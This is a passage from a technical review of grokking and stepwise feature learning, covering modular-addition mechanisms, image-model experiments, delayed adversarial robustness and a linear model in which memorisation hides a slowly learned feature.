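Restricted loss is the network's loss with every wave deleted except the constant term and the 20 terms that make up cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) for the five key frequencies. When restricted loss is low, the general solution works by itself.

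Excluded loss is the loss on the training data with only the waves of the key frequencies removed. When this loss is low, the network can fit its training pairs without the general solution, which suggests that it has memorised them.

With these measures, they divided the run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | stays high | stays high | falls |
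| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, which lasted about 8,000 epochs, the network gradually switched from recalling memorised answers for the training pairs to computing them with the general rule. The training loss stayed flat because both methods gave the right answers, and the test loss stayed flat because memorisation still spoiled the predictions on new pairs. Four more runs with other random starts went through the same phases. All five finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

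In the opening section, the signal grew in run A and the noise shrank in run B. In this network, the signal grew first and the noise shrank largely afterward. Test accuracy rose sharply during clean-up, when the sum of squared weights also fell fastest, so most of the signal's growth was over before the accuracy curve visibly changed.

Weight decay seems to have helped build the general solution as well as remove the memorised one. Without it, the network didn't grok and the excluded loss never rose, which suggests that no general circuit formed. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay. As described earlier, other networks have grokked on modular arithmetic without regularisation, so the need for it here comes from the set-up rather than the task.

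### Measuring progress without the finished network

The two progress measures depend on knowing the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the end of the run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, says that researchers usually find the mechanism in the trained network and then look for it at earlier checkpoints. Such a measure can explain a jump afterwards but can't easily forecast one, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not predict when the jump would come. They also tried a version that doesn't need the finished network, which computes the excluded loss for each of the 56 distinct frequencies and takes the largest. The plots looked broadly similar.

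A newer experiment avoids the problem in another way. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 31. At intervals, they fitted a separate output layer to the current hidden layer, using only the training pairs. They never put this new layer into the network, and used it only to test whether the current features were already good enough to generalise.

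Before starting their 20 runs, they chose to look at updates 4,500 to 12,000. In that window, every run got all its training pairs right and the training loss varied by less than 8%, yet test accuracy climbed from zero to more than 90%. The refitted output layer reached 90% test accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network did, so the features were adequate well before the network's own output layer used them well.

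They also found that the share of the variation in the hidden layer that depends only on the sum a + b rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. The network solved the task even though this share is low. Even an ideal network of a closely related kind reaches only 0.4, because its neurons unavoidably respond to other combinations of a and b as well.

In a one-block transformer, the training loss rose while test accuracy approached 100%. Unlike in stepwise learning, the features in these runs improved without a drop in training loss.

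The experiments used an unusual optimiser, though. Apart from weight decay, each update has a fixed length however small the gradient is. Unlike in plain gradient descent, the weights can therefore keep moving quickly when the loss is nearly flat. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also proved that features and test accuracy can improve while the loss stays nearly constant, but only for specially constructed starting weights. They didn't prove that training from random weights ever reaches such weights.

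### Training on the whole table

Kunin and colleagues applied their algorithm of dormant and active neurons to a network that trains on all p² pairs. Their network has one hidden layer, and its neurons square their input. Squaring gives the network the products that it needs to add angles. If a neuron adds two waves of the same frequency, with α = wa + s and β = wb + s′ for some phase shifts s and s′, then

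(cos α + cos β)² = 1 + ½cos 2α + ½cos 2β + cos(α − β) + cos(α + β)

Only the last term depends on a + b. A group of neurons with the same frequency but different phases can cancel the other terms, and Kunin and colleagues proved that six neurons are enough to do it exactly.

Each number a is encoded, unusually, as a fixed pattern x of p values shifted cyclically by a places. Given the shifted patterns for a and b, the network has to output the pattern for a + b. The pattern x is a sum of waves, and the strength m of each frequency is the size of its Fourier coefficient.

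Before any neuron becomes active, a dormant neuron gains most by turning all its weights into waves of the strongest frequency. Its rate of growth is then proportional to m³, because the pattern enters the calculation once for a, once for b and once for the target. If the longest dormant neuron has length μ, the wait before a frequency appears is at least about

√(3/2) · p^(3/2) / (μm³)

in units of time that absorb the learning rate. Halving the strength makes this minimum eight times as long. In the linear networks described earlier, it would only have doubled the wait.

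Once a group of neurons has learned a frequency, that frequency drops out of the residual, and the remaining dormant neurons turn towards the next strongest one. Learning each frequency lowers the loss by m²/p. Neurons with different frequencies don't interfere with one another, so earlier groups can stay as they are.

To test the prediction, Kunin and colleagues set p = 20 and built x from three waves, with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. For μ = 0.01, for example, the formulas give the following values.

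| Frequency | Strength | Loss before | Loss after | Minimum wait for μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.56 | 1.56 | 11 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.56 | 0.31 | 88 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.31 | 0 | 701 |

The gaps between drops can be shorter than the last column suggests, because dormant neurons may have grown while others were learning. A network with 18 hidden neurons, trained by gradient descent, learned the three frequencies in the predicted order. Its output began as a crude version of the pattern and gained detail with each new wave. A simulation of the algorithm from the same starting weights closely matched the network's behavior.

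This is a good example of stepwise learning by the strict definition, since each drop in the loss corresponds to a feature that the researchers identified independently. It can't be grokking, because training on every pair leaves none to test on.

### When every frequency is equally strong

The order in the p = 20 example comes from the pattern x, but most experiments on modular addition use a pattern that has no such order. They represent the number a by a one-hot vector, a list of p entries that are all 0 except for a 1 in position a. In the scheme of Kunin and colleagues, x then has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Kunin and colleagues subtract the constant term, and every other frequency in this pattern has strength 1.

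The formulas then give no reason for the network to learn one frequency before another. For p = 23, there are 11 distinct frequencies, the loss starts at 11/23, and learning each frequency lowers it by 1/23. Each frequency has the same minimum wait, and in a wide network each is likely to have at least one neuron with a favourable start, so the drops would come close together and might merge into one. If the network instead learned the frequencies one at a time, the loss curve would have 11 equal steps, in an order set by the random starting weights. These are inferences from the formulas, and Kunin and colleagues don't test them in their p = 20 experiment.

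In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons with one-hot inputs on all 529 pairs for p = 23, using AdamW. Every neuron ended up with a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. In a simplified version with squaring neurons, they proved that the frequencies compete inside each neuron from the start of training. The frequency with the largest initial size and the best initial match between its input and output phases grows exponentially faster than the others and comes to dominate the neuron.

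They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron learns. In the p = 20 example, the data determined the frequency. Both mechanisms can produce neurons with clean single frequencies, but the order of learning is predictable only when the data determines them.

The two analyses agree on how a neuron's input and output phases are related, although neither builds in this relation. For one-hot inputs, Kunin and colleagues derive that the phases of a neuron's two input waves should add up to the phase of its output wave. The network of He and colleagues uses the same weights for both inputs, so the output phase should be double the input phase, which is what they observed.

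However, sharing the input weights makes the output imperfect. In a network of squaring neurons with evenly spread phases, the terms in α − β cancel, but the terms in 2α and 2β remain at half strength. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the output has its main peak at the right answer, 2, and smaller peaks at 3 and 1, which are 5 + 5 and 4 + 4 modulo 7. He and colleagues call this output a "flawed indicator function" because it is close to a function that picks out only the right answer. The network still answers correctly because the main peak is higher than the others.

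One-hot coding might also explain why grokking on this task looks like a single jump. Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five frequencies, yet they describe one sudden fall in the test loss. They report that the contribution of each of the five cosines grew during training, but they don't report that the frequencies were learned one after another. With one-hot inputs, there is little reason to expect five well-separated steps, so the absence of such steps isn't evidence that the frequencies grow by a different process.

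### Changing only the amount of data

The studies differ in their data and in almost everything else, so we cannot attribute the difference between the grokking curve and the staircase to the data alone.

| | Nanda and colleagues | Kunin and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training data | 30% of pairs, p = 113 | all pairs, p = 20 | all pairs, p = 23 |
| Network | one-layer transformer | one hidden layer, squaring | one hidden layer, ReLU |
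| Number coding | one-hot | shifted pattern | one-hot |
| Loss | cross-entropy | squared error | cross-entropy |
| Training method | AdamW, weight decay 1 | gradient descent from small weights | AdamW |

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is in the appendix of Nanda and colleagues' paper. They varied only the share of pairs used for training, keeping the transformer, the modulus of 113 and the training method the same. With 10% or 20% of the pairs, the network hadn't generalised after 40,000 epochs. With 30% to 50% it grokked, sooner when it had more data. With 60% or more it generalised immediately. The time to fit the training pairs hardly changed, which agrees with what Power and colleagues found on permutations.

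With enough data, the gap disappeared but a sudden improvement remained. Nanda and colleagues report that the training and test losses fell sharply together, some way into training. But they again describe a single fall, and they trained on at most 90% of the pairs. The experiment therefore shows that adding data alone can remove grokking, but not that the same network would learn the complete table in steps.

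The finished networks all used the wave solution, including those that had grokked (trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs) and those that had generalised without a delay (trained on 60% to 90%). Their frequencies differed, but frequencies also differed between runs with the same settings. For shares from 40% to 90%, a sum of cosines at the key frequencies accounted for 91% to 99% of the variance in the output scores, except at 80%, where the network had only two key frequencies and they accounted for 64%. On the whole, a network that groks seems to learn the same kind of features as one that doesn't, so the delay isn't a property of the features.

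The share of pairs at which grokking disappears depends on the modulus. With p = 401, Nanda and colleagues found no generalisation when they trained on 5% or 10% of the pairs and immediate generalisation at 20% and 30%, with no grokking at any share they tried. Ten per cent of the pairs is about 16,000 examples, four times as many as the transformer needed to grok with p = 113, so the number of examples alone doesn't determine whether a network will generalise.

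The most suggestive result comes from ordinary rather than modular addition. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers, drawing new pairs at random for every step. There are 10 billion such pairs, so the network almost never saw one twice, and its training and test losses coincided. The average loss had several small bumps. Plotted separately, the loss for each of the six output digits had its own rapid drop, and these drops caused the bumps. The drop for the second digit, at around step 270, was invisible in the average because it overlapped with the end of the first, which had begun at about step 150.

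The network acquires separate skills at different times, which is stepwise learning or something close to it. When trained on only 700 examples of the same task, the network grokked. Similarly, on two simpler sequence tasks, networks trained on fresh data showed a sharp drop in loss with no gap between training and test loss, while those trained on 512 examples grokked.

For five-digit addition, one change in the data therefore turned stepwise learning into grokking. This is the best evidence so far that the two can have a common source, because the network and the task stayed the same. However, the published plots for the 700-example run don't separate the digits, so it isn't clear whether the test loss also fell one digit at a time. Each step in this task is also a whole output digit, a coarser unit than a single frequency, and nobody has derived the timing of the drops from equations of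 motion as Kunin and colleagues did.

### Stages of training

Recent theories are meant to cover a grokking run from beginning to end. He et al. divide it into memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation. During memorisation, frequencies compete within each neuron as they do with full data, but the missing pairs disturb the competition. Weight decay then removes the leftover noise and refines the features until each neuron has a clean frequency. Throughout, training balances lowering the loss against keeping the weights small.

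Nanda and colleagues give a slightly different account, in which the general solution grows after memorisation. In He and colleagues' account, the process that builds it is already running while the network memorises. The two are compatible if the waves start to form early but are too weak or too noisy to show up in the restricted loss. Weight decay plays a large part in the later stages of both accounts, so neither covers networks that grok without it.

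He and colleagues compare their stages with those in Tian's 2025 theory, which are lazy learning, independent feature learning and interactive feature learning. The first corresponds to the lazy regime in the lazy-to-rich account of grokking. The other two divide the rich regime according to whether the neurons develop their features separately or influence one another. This division resembles the distinction between dormant and active neurons in the work of Kunin and colleagues. In Kunin and colleagues' algorithm, though, the two kinds of learning alternate, once for each new feature, whereas Tian's stages describe the whole training run.

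A fairly simple experiment would connect these theories. It would start from the p = 20 task with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, where the steps are easy to see, and hold out a growing share of the 400 pairs while keeping the coding, loss and optimiser fixed. The network might need more than 18 hidden neurons to memorise the training pairs, in which case the full-data run should use the larger network too. If the training loss fell early and the test loss later fell in three separate drops, in order of strength, a single run would show both grokking and stepwise learning. If holding out pairs instead made all three frequencies appear together, or in a different order, memorising would be changing how the network learns its features as well as hiding them.

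## Do image models grok?

Image classifiers can grok, but researchers have mostly had to alter the training deliberately, usually by starting the network from unusually large weights. In contrast, self-supervised networks learned in the clearest steps when they started from unusually small weights.

### A thousand handwritten digits

Liu and colleagues produced grokking on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, by making two changes they describe as nonstandard. They trained on 1,000 randomly chosen images and multiplied the starting weights by a constant, which was 9 in their tests of weight decay. The network was a three-layer ReLU perceptron of width 200, trained with AdamW and a squared-error loss. It fitted the 1,000 images quickly, but its test accuracy improved much later.

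Liu and colleagues plot this delay without stating its length, but their theory gives an estimate of the same form as Kim's. If only weight decay shrinks the weights, and the network generalises once they are back to about their standard size, the delay is about ln(α)/(ηλ) steps. For α = 9 and their learning rate of η = 0.001, this is about 2,200 steps with weight decay λ = 1 and 22,000 with λ = 0.1. The measured times varied inversely with weight decay over roughly this range, but at much lower values the network generalised sooner than the formula predicts. Liu and colleagues suggest that training may favour solutions that generalise, even with little weight decay.

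The delay also depends on how the optimiser uses the gradients. *Grokfast* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2024) amplified the slowly changing part of each gradient in a similar MNIST network. This cut the delay by a factor of 22 and raised the final test accuracy from 89.8% to 91.2%. The faster run used a weight decay of 2, and strong weight decay also shortens the delay, so the amplification may not account for all of the improvement.

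Liu and colleagues call it "a bit artificial" to induce grokking with large starting weights, and they ask why modular addition groks without them. They answer that poor features hurt accuracy far less on MNIST than on modular addition. A network with poor features classifies about 95% of unseen digits correctly but does no better than chance on unseen sums, so a late improvement in features can raise accuracy much more in arithmetic.

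To test this, they blended each digit with an image whose pixels were all set to the digit's label, which makes the task trivial. With all 60,000 images, the blend had little effect on the training or test loss, so the raw pixels were already nearly good enough. The argument doesn't carry over easily to photographs, where raw pixels are much less informative about the class. If anything, it implies that photographs should be more prone to grokking than digits.

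### Is the delay on MNIST genuine?

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, argue that the MNIST result isn't genuine grokking. Like Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, they fitted a new readout (output layer) to the current features at intervals during training and compared its accuracy with the network's own. They also measured how well the features separated the classes. In modular addition, permutation composition and parity, the features improved slowly from early in training, while the network's own readout adapted faster and favoured the training examples. On MNIST, however, the features got worse at first. Chou and colleagues attribute both this decline and a poor match between the readout and the features to the training recipe.

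The MNIST run still meets the usual definition of grokking, which concerns only timing. But it looks more like run B in the opening section, where the remains of the starting weights hid a useful signal, than run A, where the signal itself took a long time to grow. It is therefore poor evidence that image features naturally form slowly.

Comparisons between large and standard starting weights can also be confounded by other training settings. In *A rationale from frequency perspective for grokking in training neural network* (2024), a network grokked on MNIST with α = 8 but not with default weights. However, the first run used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, and the second used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.02. Kumar and colleagues removed the delay by changing only the output scale, which is better evidence that laziness matters here.

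The late gain in test accuracy doesn't always last. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a three-layer perceptron on 1,000 images of digits and found that test accuracy rose late, then collapsed while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this collapse "anti-grokking". *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports the same sequence over 10 million steps without weight decay, so grokking on images doesn't require weight decay either.

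### Test accuracy that rises twice

Deeper perceptrons come closest to grokking in several steps on images. In *Deep Grokking*, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) trained networks with 4, 8 and 12 layers on MNIST, using α = 8 and a weight decay of 0.01. With 5,000 training images, the deeper networks took longer both to fit the training data and to generalise. With 7,000, the 4-layer network showed no significant grokking, but test accuracy rose sharply twice in the 8- and 12-layer networks.

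In the 12-layer network, the first rise came as training accuracy rose, and the second came after training accuracy had peaked. Only the second rise has the delay that defines grokking. The curve therefore shows ordinary generalisation followed by one late improvement. Grokking in several steps would need at least two rises after the network had fitted its training data.

Fan and colleagues also tracked the rank of each layer's features, which is roughly how many dimensions they use. On MNIST, the rank fell at the start of training, grew during the first rise in test accuracy, and fell again during the second. In the self-supervised ResNets, by contrast, each step added a dimension to the embeddings. The second fall in rank doesn't rule out a new feature, since a network could gain one useful direction while losing many useless ones. But Fan and colleagues didn't match either rise in accuracy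 to a particular feature, and two jumps in accuracy don't imply two drops in the training loss.

The features became more useful during the second rise. Fan and colleagues trained new linear classifiers on the hidden layers, keeping the network fixed, and the classifiers' test accuracy rose along with the network's. A better final readout can't explain that. The network might have been learning new features or recovering from early damage of the kind that Chou and colleagues describe, and these measurements don't distinguish the two.

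Weight decay changed the shape of the curve as well as its timing.

| Weight decay | 2,000 training images | 5,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | no generalisation | generalisation without grokking |
| 0.01 | grokking | grokking |
| 0.05 | two rises | two rises |

The network with 5,000 images didn't grok at all at a weight decay of 0.005. If the delay were inversely proportional to weight decay, the network should have grokked there after its longest delay.

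The weight norm was also a poor guide to when these networks would generalise. In networks of the same depth trained on different numbers of images, the norm fell smoothly along almost the same path, although the test curves looked quite different. Liu and colleagues' account could explain this, because it holds that more data widens the range of norms at which a network generalises. Two networks could then follow the same path but enter that range at different times. Even so, the norm alone wouldn't show when the improvement was coming.

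### Robustness that arrives late

In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) make the broadest claim about grokking in image models. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. All the networks started from weights of the standard size.

In these networks, the late improvement was in accuracy on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Humayun and colleagues use the term "delayed robustness" for when a network becomes robust to such images long after it has fitted its training data, generalised to ordinary test images, or both.

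Each adversarial example is a test image altered in ten small steps chosen to increase the network's loss, with every pixel kept close to its original value. New examples are made after every training update, so the adversarial test changes along with the network, unlike the fixed set of unseen examples in a standard grokking experiment.

Their explanation rests on a measure called local complexity. Each ReLU neuron switches on where its input turns positive, which draws a boundary through the space of possible images. Between boundaries, the output of a ReLU network is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. Local complexity estimates how many boundaries pass close to a given image x:

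LC(x) = number of neurons that switch on or off among the points x ± r·vₚ

Here v₁ to v₂₅ are mutually perpendicular random directions, and r is a small distance, 0.005 in most of the experiments. This gives 50 points around each image. The computation goes through the network layer by layer, and a high count means the output bends a lot near the image.

In a typical run, local complexity fell, rose until the network had fitted its training data, and then fell again. During the second fall, which Humayun and colleagues call region migration, the boundaries moved away from the images and gathered where the predicted class changes. The network's output then became simpler around each image, which plausibly makes small alterations to the image less damaging. Humayun and colleagues say they don't know why the migration happens so late.

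The ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 started to become robust to adversarial examples after about 10,000 steps. By about 200,000 steps, its accuracy on them nearly matched its accuracy on ordinary test images. Region migration began only after the ordinary test accuracy had converged. Similarly, the ordinary test accuracy of the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 peaked while local complexity was still rising, then held steady through the second fall in complexity. The photograph experiments therefore show that robustness improved late in training, but accuracy on ordinary images did not.

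The pattern seems reliable, at least on small tasks. A four-layer perceptron trained on 1,000 MNIST digits also started to become robust around 10,000 steps, just as local complexity began to fall for the second time. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports the same sequence in an MNIST perceptron with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. According to *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024), lazy training hardly changes the linear regions. If so, region migration is a sign that the network has left the lazy regime, a change that late robustness would share with grokking.

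However, the two kinds of delay respond differently to several changes in training. The table compares them in perceptrons trained on MNIST. The ordinary accuracy results come from Liu and colleagues and, for depth, Fan and colleagues. The robustness results come from Humayun and colleagues.

| Change in training | Late rise in ordinary test accuracy | Late rise in robustness |
|---|---|---|
| More training images | sooner | sooner |
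| More layers | later | sooner |
| More weight decay | sooner, between about 0.1 and 1 | later, between 0 and 1 |
| Standard starting weights | no delay | delay remains |

These differences suggest that the delays have at least partly different causes. The comparison isn't controlled, because the experiments on ordinary accuracy mostly used enlarged starting weights. Weight decay also had no consistent effect on when region migration happened in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. When Humayun and colleagues multiplied an MNIST network's starting weights by eight, ordinary accuracy and robustness both rose late, so the two delays can occur together.

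None of the networks described above used batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales each neuron's inputs to a common mean and spread across a batch of examples. When Humayun and colleagues added it to their CIFAR-10 networks, the delayed robustness disappeared or came much later. In a ResNet18 trained on the full ImageNet dataset with batch normalisation, local complexity kept increasing, with no sign of region migration. They note that nearly all modern, high-performing networks use batch normalisation, which is hard to reconcile with the "always" in their title.

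### The sceptical case

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that grokking is largely irrelevant to practical training. They point out that it occurs mostly on small algorithmic datasets, that it weakens as the data grow, and that attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings have failed. On other kinds of data, they say, researchers produced grokking by greatly enlarging the starting weights, and the known studies that didn't enlarge them report normal generalisation.

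They do accept that adversarial robustness and performance on data unlike the training set can improve after ordinary validation performance has levelled off. The results on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette are therefore compatible with their position, unless late robustness counts as standard grokking. It shouldn't, because the network already performed well on ordinary unseen images.

Enlarging the starting weights is no longer the only known way to delay generalisation in image models, so one part of the argument needs updating. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and vision transformers on ImageNet with a penalty against flat solutions, those where small changes to the weights hardly affect the training loss. Their measure of flatness also accounts for the size of the weights. The networks trained with this penalty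 showed delayed generalisation that resembled grokking.

This shows that a grokking-like delay is possible in large image models. But Han and colleagues say grokking doesn't typically occur in these settings, and their penalty works against a property they believe networks may need to generalise. The experiment thus supports the more general sceptical claim that image models grok only when someone interferes with their training.

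A report of grokking on the full MNIST dataset is much less convincing. Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency*, trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, for 20,000 passes through the data. At a random point after the first 5,000 passes, they began adding large constants to the loss. They report a jump in test accuracy 59 to 77 passes later, depending on the numerical precision. In exact arithmetic, adding a constant to the loss wouldn't change the gradient, so any effect must come from numerical error. The jump also followed the intervention whenever it came, so it was a response to the intervention rather than a delay that ordinary training would produce.

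The accuracies have a more basic problem. In the shorter runs, LeNet reached only 41–50% after 150 passes, while a network of this kind normally gets well over 95% of MNIST digits right. The training or the accuracy measurement was probably faulty.

Late improvement can also come from epoch-wise double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again during training. Researchers have produced this by putting wrong labels in the training data. Chou and colleagues trace one example to worsening features and a misaligned readout, much as they do for grokking on MNIST. A second fall in test error therefore does not by itself show that an image model has been slowly discovering a general rule.

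### What this means for ordinary training

No published experiment seems to show standard grokking in an image classifier trained from standard starting weights on a full dataset, without a penalty designed to delay generalisation. There are reasons to think such a delay is uncommon. Refinetti and colleagues found that classifiers first learn simple statistics, such as average colours, which already help on unseen images. Test accuracy can therefore start to rise while the network is still fitting its training data. Das and colleagues found that a well-tuned training recipe removed the effect of the scale of the starting weights on final accuracy. Researchers mainly change that scale to make image models grok.

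The evidence against very late grokking is weaker, because few ordinary runs last long enough to reveal it. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) includes eight runs of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in which no grokking occurred, but each lasted only five passes through the data. Humayun and colleagues trained a ResNet18 for 200,000 steps, which is a better test. With batches of 64 images, the smaller of the two sizes they compared, that would be 256 passes. In Liu and colleagues' MNIST experiment, a pass took only five steps, so the estimated delay of 2,200 to 22,000 steps corresponds to 440 to 4,400 passes. A similar delay on CIFAR-10 could have been missed.

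These findings concern classifiers, and they don't show whether the self-supervised networks that learn in steps also have a delay between training and test performance. Present evidence gives no reason to expect a sudden gain on ordinary images from training a classifier further once its test curve has levelled off. Its robustness may still be improving, especially if the network has no batch normalisation, but the ordinary test curve wouldn't show this.

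## The case for one mechanism: a slow learning step behind a fast fit

Grokking could be a learning step like those in a staircase, except that memorisation hides it. The argument runs as follows:

1. A network can acquire a useful feature slowly at first and then quickly, as in the sigmoid growth of a product of two small weights.
2. When training examples are limited, the network can also fit them in a quicker way that doesn't carry over to new inputs.
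3. The quick fit brings the training loss down early. By the time the useful feature arrives, little training loss remains, so its arrival shows mainly on test data.
4. The late rise in test accuracy is therefore the same kind of event as a drop between two plateaus.

The experiment on five-digit addition, where limiting the data turned steps into grokking, fits this argument well. But without equations of motion for that network, the experiment can't show whether one equation governs both kinds of run, whereas simpler models can.

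### A faint signal among chance correlations

Gning and Dohmatob analyse a model with one useful feature and many useless ones. It has to sort inputs into two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. Each input contains a core feature, which equals εy, and d nuisance features, which are random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1 that have nothing to do with the class. The core feature always gives the class away, but its signal is faint when ε is small. The model's output is

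f = uv·εy + w·z

where z lists the nuisance features, w lists their weights, and u and v are two weights that the model multiplies together. In any finite set of n training examples, some nuisance features happen to correlate with the labels. The model can use these accidents to fit the training data, but on unseen inputs they only add noise.

Let θ = εuv, so that the output is θy + w·z. The ideal solution has θ = 1 and w = 0. On an unseen input, the noise term w·z has typical size ‖w‖, the length of w, and the test accuracy is Φ(θ/‖w‖). The opening section uses this formula for runs A and B.

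The loss is half the average squared error, plus weight decay of strength λ. If u and v start out equal, the equations of motion are

dw/dt = (1 − θ)a − (B + λI)w

dθ/dt = 2θ·[ε(1 − θ − a·w) − λ]

where a holds the chance correlations between the nuisance features and the labels, B is the covariance matrix of the nuisance features in the training set, and I is the identity matrix. The nuisance weights start moving at once, even from zero. The core moves slowly because its speed contains two small factors, ε and θ itself. The factor θ comes from the product uv, as in the product model.

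While θ is still close to zero, the nuisance weights settle at ŵ = (B + λI)⁻¹a, the best fit they can achieve without the core. Let

q = 1 − a·ŵ

Without weight decay, q is the share of the variation in the training labels that the nuisance features can't explain. The gradient is zero at the point where u = v = 0 and w = ŵ. Near this point θ grows at the rate 2(εq − λ), so the core feature can grow only if

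εq > λ

If this condition holds, the point is a saddle, and training moves away from it unless u and v start at exactly opposite values. Otherwise, every run ends there without learning the core feature.

When λ is zero, the condition is that q is positive. With fewer nuisance features than examples, q averages 1 − d/n. With more nuisance features than examples, q is zero, so the model memorises its training labels perfectly, no error remains to increase θ, and test accuracy stays near chance. At least without weight decay, the model can therefore learn the core feature after classifying every training example correctly only if some training loss remains for the feature to remove.

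As θ grows, the nuisance weights have less left to explain, and they follow it down along w = (1 − θ)ŵ. Putting this into the equation for θ, with λ = 0, gives

dθ/dt = 2εq·θ(1 − θ)

This logistic equation also governs each step in the product model and in the simplified Barlow Twins model, so the core feature of a grokking model follows the same equation as a mode in stepwise learning.

### A run with 400 examples

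In one experiment, Gning and Dohmatob used 400 examples, 360 nuisance features, ε = 0.01 and no weight decay. With these settings q is about 0.1, so θ grows at a rate of 0.002, and the nuisance weights settle at length √(d/(n − d)) = 3. The table shows a typical run that starts with θ = 0.01 and ‖w‖ = 1. As before, time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

| Time | Core θ | Nuisance ‖w‖ | Training loss | Test loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
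|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 50% | 50% |
| 500 | 0.03 | 2.92 | 0.047 | 4.7 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 2.79 | 0.043 | 4.3 | 99.9% | 51% |
| 2,000 | 0.36 | 1.93 | 0.021 | 2.1 | 100% | 57% |
| 3,000 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 0.19 | 100% | 91% |
| 3,500 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.0003 | 0.03 | 100% | over 99.9% |

By the same theory, training accuracy passes 99% at about time 15, while test accuracy takes about 200 times as long to pass 95%, at about time 3,100. These values are approximate because the theory assumes that the nuisance weights keep up with θ, and q varies by about a fifth between random training sets of this size. In the simulations, the time to reach 95% test accuracy agreed with the formula.

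The training loss falls twice. Fitting the nuisance features removes about 95% of it, and the core feature removes the rest. On an ordinary plot the second drop would be hard to see, and training accuracy doesn't reveal it because it is already at its ceiling. The test loss first rises almost fivefold, then falls in proportion to the training loss. Once the nuisance weights have settled, the two losses are

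training loss = ½q(1 − θ)²  and  test loss = (1 − θ)²/(2q)

so the test loss is 1/q² times the training loss, or about 100 times here. The arrival of the core feature therefore lowers both losses simultaneously. Judged by accuracy, this run groks. Judged by training loss, it has a plateau followed by a drop that marks a newly learned feature.

The ratio θ/‖w‖ doubles about every 350 units of time, like the signal-to-noise ratio in runs A and B. At first, most of the gain comes from growth in θ. By time 2,300, θ has risen fiftyfold to 0.5, but test accuracy is only 63%. After that, θ can at most double, and most of the gain comes from the shrinking nuisance weights. Nanda and colleagues found a similar order in modular addition. They needed weight decay or dropout, but here the gradient alone removes the nuisance weights as the core makes them redundant.

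### What more data changes

With 36,000 examples, q is 0.99 and the same formulas give a typical learning step. The training loss falls quickly to about 0.49 as the random starting values of the nuisance weights decay, stays nearly flat until about time 80, and then drops towards zero. The test loss is almost identical throughout, and the two accuracies rise together. So in this model, changing only the number of examples turns a plateau and a drop into grokking.

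The core feature is half learned at time 230 with 36,000 examples and at time 2,300 with 400 examples. The model trained on 400 examples memorises them, and it learns the feature ten times more slowly because the nuisance weights have removed nine tenths of the error that drives θ. Memorisation therefore delays learning of the feature as well as hiding it.

Even a late feature doesn't account for the whole delay when d is very close to n. With 395 nuisance features and 400 examples, the settled nuisance weights have length 8.9, so a half-learned core gives a test accuracy of only 54%. The nuisance weights have to shrink much further before the core can outweigh them. According to Gning and Dohmatob, reaching a given test accuracy then takes longer than learning the core to a fixed level, by about

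ln(1/q) / (4εq)

This extra time grows faster than the time needed to learn the core. They also warn that plateaus in training error and delayed generalisation concern different measurements. An explanation of grokking has to cover both why a feature is slow to appear and why the model does badly on unseen inputs in the meantime. In their model, the nuisance weights cause this poor performance.

The model responds to changes in its starting weights as stepwise feature learning does. In the 400-example run, making the starting value of θ ten times larger brings generalisation forward by about 1,150 units of time, and the simulations confirmed that the timing depends logarithmically on the starting value. On MNIST, by contrast, Liu and colleagues produced grokking by making the starting weights larger.

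Weight decay also slows the core's growth in this model, whereas in most grokking experiments it speeds up generalization. It stops the growth at θ = 1 − λ/(εq). With λ = 0.0005 in the 400-example run, θ would level off at about 0.5 and test accuracy at 63%. Reaching 95% requires λ below about 0.00017. The model therefore shows that a hidden step can produce grokking, but it can't explain the many runs in which more weight decay shortened the delay.

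It also differs from the modular-addition runs of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, in which test accuracy rose while the training loss stayed nearly flat. In the table, the training loss falls by more than 95% as test accuracy rises from 51% to 91%. If a hidden step produced the improvement in those runs, something other than a fall in training loss must have driven it.

### A direction that the network has to find

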